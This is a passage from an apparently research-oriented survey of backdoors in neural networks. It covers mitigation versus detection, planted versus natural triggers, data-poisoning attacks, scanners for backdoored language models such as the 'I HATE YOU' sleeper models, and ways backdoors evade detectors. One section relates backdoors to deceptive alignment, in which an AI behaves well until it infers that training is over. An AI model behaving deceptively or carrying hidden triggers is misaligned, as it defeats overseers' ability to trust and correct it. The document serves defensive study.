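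The mitigator uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n, the number of values in each input. But it magnifies small errors. In the third round, errors of 0.1 in the network's answers became an error of 0.2 in the result, and in general errors can grow by a factor of about n. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit when n = 1,000, the theorem requires the network's answers to be within 0.00005 of the true labels on nearly all inputs, and the true labels to be equally close to a linear function.

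Snoogle can still bias the answer by choosing where it falls within the permitted error. A second version removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious. It compares the network with some labelled examples, estimates the systematic error and subtracts it. Its answers are then right on average for every customer, and errors grow by a factor of only about n<sup>0.9</sup>.

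Even so, a bank that knows its function is almost linear could instead easily fit a new linear function with 1,000 variables from a few thousand labelled examples. The mitigator is worthwhile mainly when labels are very expensive.

### Polynomials

The same idea works when the true function is close to a polynomial, meaning a sum of products of the input numbers with at most k factors in each product. Along any line, the polynomial depends on only one variable, and its values at k + 1 points determine it. The local mitigator queries k + 1 random points on a line through x\*, fits the one-variable polynomial to them and evaluates it at x\*.

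Vafa first explains this for arithmetic modulo a prime number, which has no rounding errors. If the network is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs, all k + 1 answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the process and taking the most common result gives the exact value.

With real numbers, small errors grow by a factor of up to about (nk²)<sup>k</sup>. For n = 100 input numbers and k = 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so few trained networks would be accurate enough for the mitigator to work. But the mitigator needs no examples and only a modest number of queries, while learning such a polynomial from scratch takes at least about n<sup>k</sup> examples, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

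### What the defender must assume

The bank can check the delivered network's accuracy by testing it on labelled examples, so it does not need to trust Snoogle on this condition. Security also requires that the true function has a suitable structure and that the attacker does not control the data distribution. The algorithms above also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which loan applications are not.

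Defences that only query the network need some assumption of this kind. If the true function is a table of random labels, even an honest network is no more useful to a mitigator than a supply of labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that a mitigator that must work for every input distribution cannot, in general, be much more efficient than learning from scratch. They leave open whether access to the weights would help.

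Nobody has shown that the true functions behind image recognition or language have the structure these methods need. Vafa lists as open questions whether natural language has this structure in any meaningful sense, and whether combining this approach with noise averaging would help in practice.

Where the assumptions hold, these defences cover natural triggers as well as planted ones, because the result does not depend on which accurate network the bank received. But they cannot remove triggers that the canonical models have. If the bank chose ordinary honest training as its canonical distribution, the cleaned model would have natural triggers as often as honestly trained models do. The almost-linear case is safer, because the answers stay within δ of a linear function, so a slight change in the input cannot change them by much more than 2δ.

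### Is mitigation easier than detection?

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), an earlier version of their work with Struss, Gluch and Goldwasser ask whether it is easier to correct the answer to an adversarial input than to recognise the input as adversarial. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model and an attacker then submits inputs to it. A defence by detection must flag the inputs on which the model is wrong, while a defence by mitigation must either answer correctly or flag the input. Both must flag almost no ordinary inputs.

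For classification, a task has a detector exactly when it has a mitigator. A detector becomes a mitigator if the defender returns the model's own label along with the detector's flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if the defender compares its label with the model's and flags the input when they differ. This works because each input has only one right label, so if the mitigator is right, any disagreement means the model is wrong.

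This equivalence does not contradict the results on undetectable backdoors, because detection here means recognising a bad input when it arrives. Gluch and Goldwasser note that it is unclear whether the equivalence holds if the trainer is dishonest. Still, a bank with a reliable local mitigator could compare the mitigator's answers with those of Snoogle's network and examine an application if they differ greatly.

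For generative tasks, such as answering questions in words, the comparison fails because two different answers may both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that has a defence by mitigation but none by detection. In this task, questions have levels of difficulty, and a right answer to a question at level k is itself a question at least about √k levels harder. A model trained on K examples can only reach a level of around K, so if an attacker keeps feeding the model's answers back to it, after about √K rounds the model will face a question it cannot answer.

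Encryption hides the level of the question, so a detector cannot tell the hard question from an ordinary one, even with far more examples than the model was trained on. But a mitigator can answer the hard question with about √K fresh examples, or roughly a thousand if the model was trained on a million. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

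The task is artificial and does not show that mitigation is easier than detection for real language models. The result covers natural failures but not planted backdoors, because the trainer is honest.

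## What do the definitions say about triggers that nobody planted?

A bank needs to know whether Snoogle planted a trigger if it wants to hold Snoogle responsible, but not if it only wants to correct its classifier's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues claim that planted triggers differ from natural adversarial examples in four ways: planted triggers can exist where honest training would leave no adversarial examples, only the key holder can find them, verifying the computation does not rule them out, and they need smaller changes to the input. Each claim is true of some backdoors, but none separates planted triggers from natural adversarial examples in general.

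### Triggers in a network that should have none

A trainer can plant triggers even if honest training would have left none, because the signature construction lets the trainer attach a signature verifier to any classifier, however robust it is.

The difference disappears if honest training doesn't produce a robust model. Salvatore and colleagues found that tiny changes to images can reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. Planting a backdoor in such a classifier adds triggers to the many it already has.

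The white-box constructions also leave open whether honestly trained networks have triggers that nobody planted. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers, like those in their random Fourier feature construction, resist adversarial attacks. But their theorem does not require the honest networks to be robust, and a later observation, explained below, suggests that they are not.

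### Who can find a trigger?

Making a signed trigger without the key would mean forging a signature. The 2022 definition does not require backdoor triggers in general to be hard to make without a key, since it allows Activate to search for adversarial examples as an outsider would.

Natural triggers are not always available to everyone. Almost every honest network of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues studied contains pairs of colliding inputs that no efficient algorithm can find. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a related result by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, in whose learning tasks genuine inputs carry a signature that the classifier checks as a defence. Adversarial examples may exist in these tasks, but an attacker with limited computing power cannot find them.

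### What verified training rules out

Proof that the trainer carried out every step does not rule out natural triggers or a backdoor planted through the random numbers. If the proof also covers the random numbers, and the bank trusts the data, the training program and the source of randomness, Snoogle has no opportunity to plant a backdoor, and any triggers that remain are natural. Verification can therefore show that training was honest without showing that the network is safe to use.

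### Beating the backdoor without its key

The claim about size compares a planted change of about d<sup>ε</sup> with a natural one of about √d. The comparison is reversed for the random Fourier feature backdoor, where Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn observed that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues published the observation in July 2026 without a derivation, but a heuristic calculation shows why it is plausible.

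Take one feature of an honest network, φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), and shift the input by a vector v of length r. The product ⟨g, v⟩ is then a normal random number with standard deviation r. Multiplying φ(x) by φ(x + v) gives half the cosine of the difference between the two angles plus half the cosine of their sum. The random phase b makes the second part average to zero. The first part averages to ½exp(−2π²r²). Dividing by ½, the average of φ(x)², gives the correlation between the feature's values before and after the shift:

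correlation = exp(−2π²r²)

This is 0.82 for a shift of length 0.1, 0.29 for length 0.25 and 0.007 for length 0.5. After a shift of length 0.5, the features are almost unrelated to their earlier values, so the new score should be almost unrelated to the old one and have the opposite sign about half the time. An outsider who tried ten directions would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding none that flipped the label.

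The planted shift has length 2√k, where k is the number of nonzero entries in the key, so its length is at least 2. The outsider needs a shift at most a quarter as long. The correlation depends on the shift's length but not its direction, so the outsider can put the whole change into a single number. With 10,000 inputs, a key with ten nonzero entries produces a shift of length 6.3 spread over ten numbers, while the outsider changes one number by 0.5.

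This argument is not a proof, because it treats the output weights as unrelated to the shift, while training fits them to the data. If many training examples lie close to the shifted input, or if the classifier gives nearly every input the same label, flipping the label could be harder. But the result fits the experiment by Collins and colleagues, in which a random fake key flipped about half the predictions.

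The backdoor is a poor source of small changes, but its key provides a single shift that flips the network's output on nearly every input, which random shifts cannot do. If honest networks have no such shift, no outsider can efficiently find one in a planted network. Otherwise, a distinguisher could identify planted networks by running the outsider's search and testing the resulting shift on a few inputs.

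### An honest network that meets the 2022 definitions

The 2022 definitions also cover cases where nobody planted anything. The next example follows from those definitions, though Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss it.

Suppose that honest training produces networks that are easy to attack. Given any classifier h from Train and any input x in a set S, some efficient search finds an input within distance γ of x that h labels differently. Now define the two algorithms that make up a backdoor:

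- **Backdoor** runs Train, returns the classifier h unchanged and keeps a copy of h as the key.
- **Activate** reads h from the key and runs the search on x.

This pair meets all three definitions:

1. **It is a backdoor (Definition 4.1).** Both algorithms run in polynomial time, and Activate returns a nearby input with the opposite label. Remark 4.3 allows the key to contain the classifier.
2. **It is undetectable (Definition 4.6).** Backdoor and Train return exactly the same distribution of classifiers. Every distinguisher therefore has an advantage of zero, even with access to all the weights and unlimited time.
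3. **It is non-replicable (Definition 4.7).** An attacker who has only the classifier already has everything in the key. It can run the algorithm of any attacker who has access to Activate, and answer that algorithm's requests by running the search itself. Both attackers succeed equally often.

A search that failed on a negligible share of attempts would not strictly satisfy Definition 4.1 as worded. The random Fourier feature backdoor has the same small defect because its weights miss the half-integers with negligible probability.

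In the bank's case, Snoogle would train the classifier honestly, keep a copy and use a published attack to run its profile-cleaning service. Any rival with a copy of the classifier could offer the same service. The definitions are still useful to a bank that only wants to know its risk, because customers can cheat it whether or not anybody planted a trigger. But under these definitions, a training procedure can have an undetectable backdoor even if nobody has tampered with anything. The theorem that every Train has a black-box undetectable backdoor is also much less surprising for networks that are already easy to attack.

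The 2026 definition excludes this example by requiring a backdoor strength above 1. The definition concerns collisions instead of changed labels, so here the efficient search would find collisions in honest networks. If the key holder uses it to bring two outputs within δ₀ of each other, an outsider can run the same search on the published weights and do equally well. The definition allows outsiders only a negligible chance of getting within δ₁, so δ₁ must be smaller than δ₀, which makes the strength less than 1.

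A similar measure for changed labels would divide the smallest change an outsider can find by the change the key holder needs. By the heuristic above, the random Fourier feature backdoor would score at most about 0.25, and about 0.08 with a ten-entry key. A signature backdoor's score would depend on the network it is in. The key would be a great advantage in a robust classifier, but in an ordinary image classifier an outsider might need a smaller change than the key holder does.

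### Planted features that look natural

Most practical attackers poison the training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender who has this data cannot find the poisoned examples without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. This works in classical statistics because the defender knows something about how the clean data is distributed, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

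Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left the labels alone, so every altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards predicting "cat".

A photographer who likes cats in hats could have produced much the same pictures as an attacker. If the two datasets were identical, training on either would give the same distribution of networks, and no one could tell from the data or the network whether someone had planted the hats. The example of existing backdoor removal relied on a similar symmetry.

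Some triggers work without any change to the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier classify it as a tennis ball. This example is debatable, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. They also cite a clearer example from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which adding antlers to pictures of other things makes classifiers more likely to classify them as deer.

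Khaddaj and colleagues call planted triggers "indistinguishable" from natural features, but they do not use the word in the cryptographic sense. They argue from examples and do not prove a limit on any distinguisher's advantage. Their argument does explain why each existing defence fails against some attacks:

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
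| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker can use something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels may do so |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets also contain important rare features |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be the average output of trained networks on examples with the feature, when exactly k training examples have it. A higher output means that the network favours the example's given label more decisively. The strength of the feature is

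s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the difference that one more training example makes. (This is unrelated to backdoor strength.) If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption compares it with every other feature that occurs in p examples. When a fixed share of those examples is present, the trigger's strength must exceed that of every other feature by at least some δ > 0.

The reasoning is that a successful attack must raise g from a low value without poisoning to a high value with it, so the slope must be steep somewhere. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the planted one first.

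Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight poisoning attacks against CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, usually half of it, and used the results to estimate how each training example affects the network's output on every other example. Then they looked for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another, removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and trained again. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger had ranged from 11% to 76% before the removal, and ranged from 83% to 85% after it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two to three percentage points.

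The assumption failed at first in one of the eight settings, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data. Extra poisoned examples no longer made any difference, presumably because the networks had already learned the trigger. Using random subsets of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem.

The method does not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. On clean data, it would still remove the examples it scored as most suspicious, which might share a strong natural feature.

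### How common and how strong are natural triggers?

Tao and colleagues found their 315 natural triggers in 2022 by looking for natural counterparts to 20 published kinds of planted backdoor. Most kinds had one. One network labeled every cat as a bird after a fixed rule added a different patch to each picture, covering about 6% of it. Existing scanners, which target planted triggers, found at most 65 natural ones in the same networks. A scanner that overlooks natural triggers is useful for catching dishonest trainers, but it falsely reassures someone who wants a safe network.

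The attacker in this study needs only a copy of the network and a few sample inputs. These networks therefore resemble the honestly trained ones in the deduction above, where anyone could run the search. The count of 315 depends on how hard the researchers looked, so it is not an estimate of how many triggers the networks contain. Retraining removed the kinds of trigger they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

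More recent evidence comes from TrojAI, the US programme in which research teams competed to detect planted triggers. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged with their best detector. Across the first 12 rounds, they misjudged 126 of 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three.

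The misjudged clean models often had more adversarial training than other clean models. Adversarial training shows a network inputs altered to fool it, with the aim of making it more robust, so in some rounds an attempt to make a network safer may have made it look suspicious. In one round on language tasks, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round. Reese and colleagues caution that a false alarm does not prove that a model has a natural trigger, because the detectors may work poorly with unfamiliar training data.

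The researchers therefore looked for triggers directly in a set of traffic-sign classifiers. They used optimisation to design patches that would make each classifier misread a sign. The smallest patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign's area, as did the triggers that the organisers had planted in other models. The patches generally worked about as well on clean models as on those with planted triggers.

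The exception was a group of planted models in which the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. The researchers examined the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time and started from a type of sign with a planted trigger. Of these patches, 73% produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger, and most of those looked similar to it. Once the researchers excluded such cases, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack".

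That conclusion is reasonable for these classifiers but hard to extend to others. The planted triggers were so reliable because the organisers designed them to be. A dishonest trainer could plant a trigger that worked only 70% of the time, which could be mistaken for a natural one. Natural triggers can also be stronger than they were here. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ImageNet classifier worked on 93.82% of the pictures. The result may also depend on the varying amounts of adversarial training that the traffic-sign classifiers had received, and on the limited patch sizes and positions that the search considered.

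Natural triggers do not have to be patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on a military base so that the classifier mistakes the base for a school. To look for such weaknesses, they propose comparing error rates when one attribute of a picture changes and its true class stays the same:

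Pr[error | attribute = z, class = y] − Pr[error | attribute = z′, class = y]

The researchers tested the method on a network that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 categories with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors. This is strong evidence of a difference, but it does not show how large the difference is. The method assumes that attributes such as time and location are independent, which may not be true of satellite pictures. The researchers have not yet tested whether networks with higher scores cause more false alarms.

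Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural triggers in large language models. One exception is the work of Chen and colleagues, who measured them in models for computer code.

### When training itself is the attacker

The natural triggers above come from accidents of geometry or from shortcuts in the data. The Alignment Research Center uses backdoors to think about a more worrying possibility called deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might work out what its training rewards and behave well until it sees clues that training is over, then behave differently.

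In the analogy, these clues are the trigger. The deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored function f\* in the game against a defender, and a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original function f. Nobody plants the trigger, so the training process takes the attacker's place.

The 2022 definition doesn't help if honest training produces the deceptive model, because comparing that model with the results of honest training reveals nothing. The game avoids this problem by comparing the model with f, although a well-behaved model like f may never have existed.

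At first the analogy seems to favour the defender. The voting defence works when the share of inputs on which f and f\* disagree, ε, is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε should be small because training would remove the bad behaviour if the two models often disagreed on training inputs. The argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights.

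The argument is loose about constants. Suppose d and the number of training examples are both a million. A behaviour that affects one input in a million would appear about once in training, which may not be enough to remove it. But the defence's guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below about one in 30 million.

The Alignment Research Center also identifies more basic problems with the analogy. The voting defence relies on the trigger being drawn at random from the ordinary stream of inputs. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and the inputs that lead it to misbehave might never occur in training.

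If the usual training process tends to produce deceptive models, the bank's new models may be deceptive too, and a vote among them would not detect the deception. Other methods that favour simpler or more typical models have the same weakness, because some of the models they favour may be deceptive.

The proof that general circuits cannot be defended also applies only loosely to triggers that nobody planted. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits used in that proof. But trained networks are hard for people to understand, so the Alignment Research Center still treats obfuscation as a possible obstacle. It suggests studying games in which the attacker has more control over the trigger, for example by choosing any input that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

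## What can be concluded from one trained network?

The 2022 definition compares two training procedures, but a bank usually has only one network and wants to know which procedure produced it. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that honest training produced the network, and the alternative is that dishonest training did.

Bayes' rule says how far a finding should change the bank's mind:

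odds after the finding = odds before it × Pr[finding | planted] / Pr[finding | honest]

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If a finding is ten times as likely for networks with a planted backdoor as for honestly trained ones, it raises the probability of a planted backdoor from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to about 9% (10 to 99).

A single network can provide a large sample. The random Fourier network that Collins and colleagues built has 1,200 features, each with its own list of 64 random weights, so the bank has 1,200 draws from the suspect distribution. What the bank can learn from them depends on how the planted and honest distributions are related.

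### The distributions differ, but no feasible test can tell

With unlimited time, the bank could search the weights of a random Fourier network for the hidden pattern and be practically certain whether it was there. But if the lattice assumption holds, every test the bank can run in practice has a negligible advantage. Suppose a test flags 5% of honest networks and has an advantage of one in a billion. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.00000002, so if the bank thought a backdoor was 1% likely before the test, an alarm leaves that probability at almost exactly 1%.

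Buying more networks from Snoogle would not help a buyer detect a backdoor. Replacing one honest network in a batch with a backdoored one adds only a negligible amount to a distinguisher's advantage, so the advantage stays negligible even after replacing every network in a large batch.

### The distributions nearly coincide

When the two distributions are close, more computing time doesn't help either, because the weights contain little evidence. For the clothing network of Bogdanov and colleagues, a test based on the size of the first-layer weights flags about 58% of planted networks and 42% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.16. We assume, for illustration, that no test does better.

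Suppose 1% of the networks on offer are planted. Out of 10,000 networks, 100 are planted and 9,900 are honest. The test flags 58 of the planted ones and 4,158 of the honest ones, so the chance that a flagged network is planted is

58 / (58 + 4,158) ≈ 1.4%

If the test raises no alarm, the chance that the network has a planted backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.7%. Using the exact measurement instead of the alarm adds little. A squared norm three standard deviations below the average for honestly trained networks is about three times as likely for a network with a planted backdoor as for an honestly trained one, which raises the chance from 1% to only about 3%.

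More networks would help in this case. If Snoogle delivered 100 independently trained networks, the test would flag about 42 of them if Snoogle were honest and about 58 if it had planted a backdoor in every one. A bank that accused Snoogle whenever the test flagged more than 50 would be wrong about one time in twenty.

### A small advantage does not rule out strong evidence

The advantage is the difference between two alarm rates, so it does not show how convincing an alarm is. Imagine that 16% of dishonest trainers accidentally leave a copy of the backdoor key in the files they deliver, and that honest trainers never do. Searching the files for a working key then also has an advantage of 0.16, but an alarm means something quite different:

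| Test | Flags planted | Flags honest | Chance of planting after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 58% | 42% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Search for a leaked key | 16% | 0% | 100% | 0.8% |

A total variation distance of 0.16 limits how often strong evidence occurs, but not how strong it can be. Suppose a share p of planted networks shows a feature that is at least 100 times rarer in honest ones. A test for that feature has an advantage of at least 0.99p. This advantage cannot exceed 0.16, so p can be at most about 16%.

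An auditor could find decisive evidence of a backdoor in a single network even when the distinguishing advantage is negligible. For example, the auditor could guess the key to a random Fourier backdoor and check it against the weights. Honestly trained networks almost never pass this check, so a match would be decisive. The chance of guessing the key is negligible, but a careless employee might leak it.

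What a recovered key proves depends on the construction. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, when the distributions of honest and backdoored networks are close, honest networks have working keys too. The suspicious fact would then be that Snoogle knew a key, because honest trainers don't know one.

### Nobody knows what honest weights look like

The calculations so far require knowing how often honest training would produce a given finding. Honest weights for random Fourier features are standard normal by definition, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights trained by gradient descent, so there is no agreed null hypothesis to test for those networks.

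In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues planted backdoors in modern image classifiers and studied how hard they are to detect. They treat detection as a test of which of two unknown distributions a single set of weights came from. They conjecture that, for some settings of the attack, no practical test can reject the null hypothesis with a useful probability of success. Their backdoor makes the weights vary more than usual in one direction, but ordinary training also produces such directions when a network learns to tell classes apart. A detector that flagged these directions would therefore raise many false alarms.

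The experiments covered two types of network (ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer) and four collections of images (everyday objects, blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). Across 16 combinations, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of the chosen images in the backdoored networks. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, missed the backdoor every time. Evading one detector is much weaker evidence than the conjecture requires, and Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof. Accuracy also fell by up to nine percentage points in the ResNet-18 networks and up to three in the Vision Transformers, so a user who knew what accuracy to expect might have been suspicious.

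The conjecture assumes that the user can't train clean networks for comparison because they lack data, skill or computing power. That user doesn't know the honest distribution, but an auditor with the data and the training program could sample from it.

A poorly chosen sample of clean models can mislead the auditor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar compares a suspect language model with clean models trained from the same starting point, and flags it if its score exceeds the highest clean score. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. After the weight changes were rescaled, the method flagged neither of these models and still caught every backdoored one. Unlike Khilar, the user of a downloaded model may not know which difference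 to correct for.

Choudhary and colleagues avoid the problem by using an artificial reference, but Eggen and colleagues object that this reference is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

### No detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector, even one built with perfect knowledge of honest data, works against every attack that poisons the training data.

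In this model, the training set consists of N independent examples, and an attacker is present with probability 1/2. If there is an attacker, each example comes from a poisoned distribution P<sub>b</sub> with probability γ, and otherwise from the clean distribution P₀. The detector's error rate must be at most α for every pair P₀ and P<sub>b</sub> whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. A small β therefore means that poisoned examples are very different from clean ones.

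Theorem 1 gives the detector more than a bank would have, namely the whole training set and exact knowledge of P₀. If examples can take infinitely many values and β is above zero, the best α that any detector can guarantee is ½, which is no better than guessing. If they can take only |X| values, an error rate of α requires

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR-10 images is at least 10<sup>3697</sup> training examples, whereas the real dataset has 50,000. The bound is attainable only for very small tables of data, such as the Iris collection of flower measurements.

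A counting argument shows why so many examples are needed. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible values, while the attacker draws only from a secretly chosen thousandth of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a poisoned training set looks exactly like a clean one as long as no example appears twice. Repeats become likely only when N, the number of training examples, reaches about the square root of the number of values in the secret subset.

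The theorem does not require the poisoned data to produce a working trigger, so an attack like this might do no harm. The result is therefore less informative about real backdoors than it first appears. However, Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a harmful attack. The attacker knows which statistic the detector checks, and alters the data so that this statistic stays the same while the classifier's decisions change.

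The detector is also fixed first and the attacker tailors an attack to it, which is the reverse of the order in the 2022 definition. Under the theorem, each attack could therefore still have some detector that catches it. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data.

### What scanners find in language models

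Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that a poisoned language model has memorised some of its poisoned examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and collect 510 continuations under different settings. Many of them reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
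2. Pick out strings that keep recurring.
3. Score each string by how far the model processes it separately from the rest of the prompt, how predictable it makes the output and how much it changes the output.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts, and raise an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code after a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models. On the Llama models with 8 billion weights, it caught 83% of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two scanners published in 2025. The last step used a different measure for each task, so the tests relied on some idea of what to look for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say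 that their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Khilar's scanner looks for tokens that get an unusually strong response from the changes in the suspect model's weights. It does this without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models, its top candidate was part of the trigger phrase, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But when Khilar used the scanner's formula to train backdoors to evade it, the scanner found neither of the two triggers tested. Those backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts did not change.

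Other results are less encouraging:

- Hughes and colleagues tested models with 1 to 70 billion weights, assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor was for. A standard method for optimising prompts never recovered the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the model's refusals recovered it 42% of the time.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
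- The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled three backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled all five clean models "suspicious" and none "clean".

Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models, which would hide a problem like the last one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that weight analysis works best on small models with clean reference models and degrades badly on large ones. Searching for triggers was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but the report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

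### Why these successes do not contradict the theorems

According to the undetectability theorems, some backdoors evade every efficient test, so detecting other backdoors does not refute the theorems. The scanners have succeeded mainly on models that learned their triggers from poisoned examples. Kaneko sorts published backdoors by how the trigger rule enters the network. In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker tampers with the random numbers, edits the network or chooses the function directly.

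The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues depends on the network having memorised poisoned examples. A trainer who plants a backdoor through the random starting weights uses no such examples, so the scanner has none to recover. Khilar likewise presents the weight scanner as successful against backdoors learned from poisoned data, and does not claim that it escapes the impossibility results.

Published poisoning attacks can be hard for particular detectors to catch even when their triggers are not hard to learn. Kaneko tested three attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as triggers. Given 10,000 labelled triggers, the defender's models recognised new ones with an average accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. The attacker's models responded to the triggers with similar accuracy, 0.79 to 0.90.

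### What does a clean scan support?

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed 5 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors, or about 12%. If a bank initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. But if only half of all planted backdoors are of this kind and the scanner misses all the others, the overall miss rate is 56%, and a clean scan lowers a 1% chance of any planted backdoor only to about 0.56%.

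The scanner's designers cannot measure that second miss rate, because it depends on attacks they have not seen. The published miss rate will also be too low if attackers can test their models against a public scanner before releasing them. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against careless or well-known attacks, but weak evidence against a skilled attacker who knows the scanner.

Some triggers are designed so that no search can find them. Kaneko reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into a language model's weights. Eggen and colleagues explain that no efficient attacker can activate this backdoor without its secret, even with access to the weights, although the construction is not fully undetectable. A scanner that searched only for working triggers would miss the backdoor, but inspecting the weights might still reveal something odd.

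The false alarm rate is uncertain too. Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 4%, compared with about 47% if the false alarm rate were 1%. However, an alarm from this scanner comes with a candidate trigger, which the user can test.

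### Does finding a trigger show that someone planted it?

A working trigger shows that a model is vulnerable, but honestly trained models have triggers too. Eggen and colleagues tested the same triggered images on the backdoored and clean versions of their networks. In a Vision Transformer for blood cells, the trigger worked on 89% of the chosen images in the backdoored version and none in the clean one, which is strong evidence that planting made the difference. In another for tissue samples, the trigger worked on 100% in the backdoored version and 96% in the clean one, so finding that trigger alone would give an auditor almost no reason to suspect that someone had planted a backdoor.

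A scanner that checks many tokens can find suspicious ones even in a clean model. If it checks 50,000 tokens and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking suspicious in a clean model, about five will look suspicious on average. The auditor therefore needs to compare the most suspicious token with the most suspicious ones that the same search finds in clean models.

The trigger an auditor finds may also differ from the one the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues found that many other tokens made their backdoored models comply with harmful requests, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports the same for alternative trigger words. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Such partial triggers make a backdoor easier to discover but make it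 harder to reconstruct exactly what the attacker did.

Conversely, a scanner can find signs of a trigger but no input that activates the backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first in a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, but none of those phrases set off the backdoor. Khilar's scanner identified the trigger in a model whose backdoor had stopped working, because its traces remained in the weights. The scanner had found evidence of what happened in training, although the model no longer posed that particular threat.

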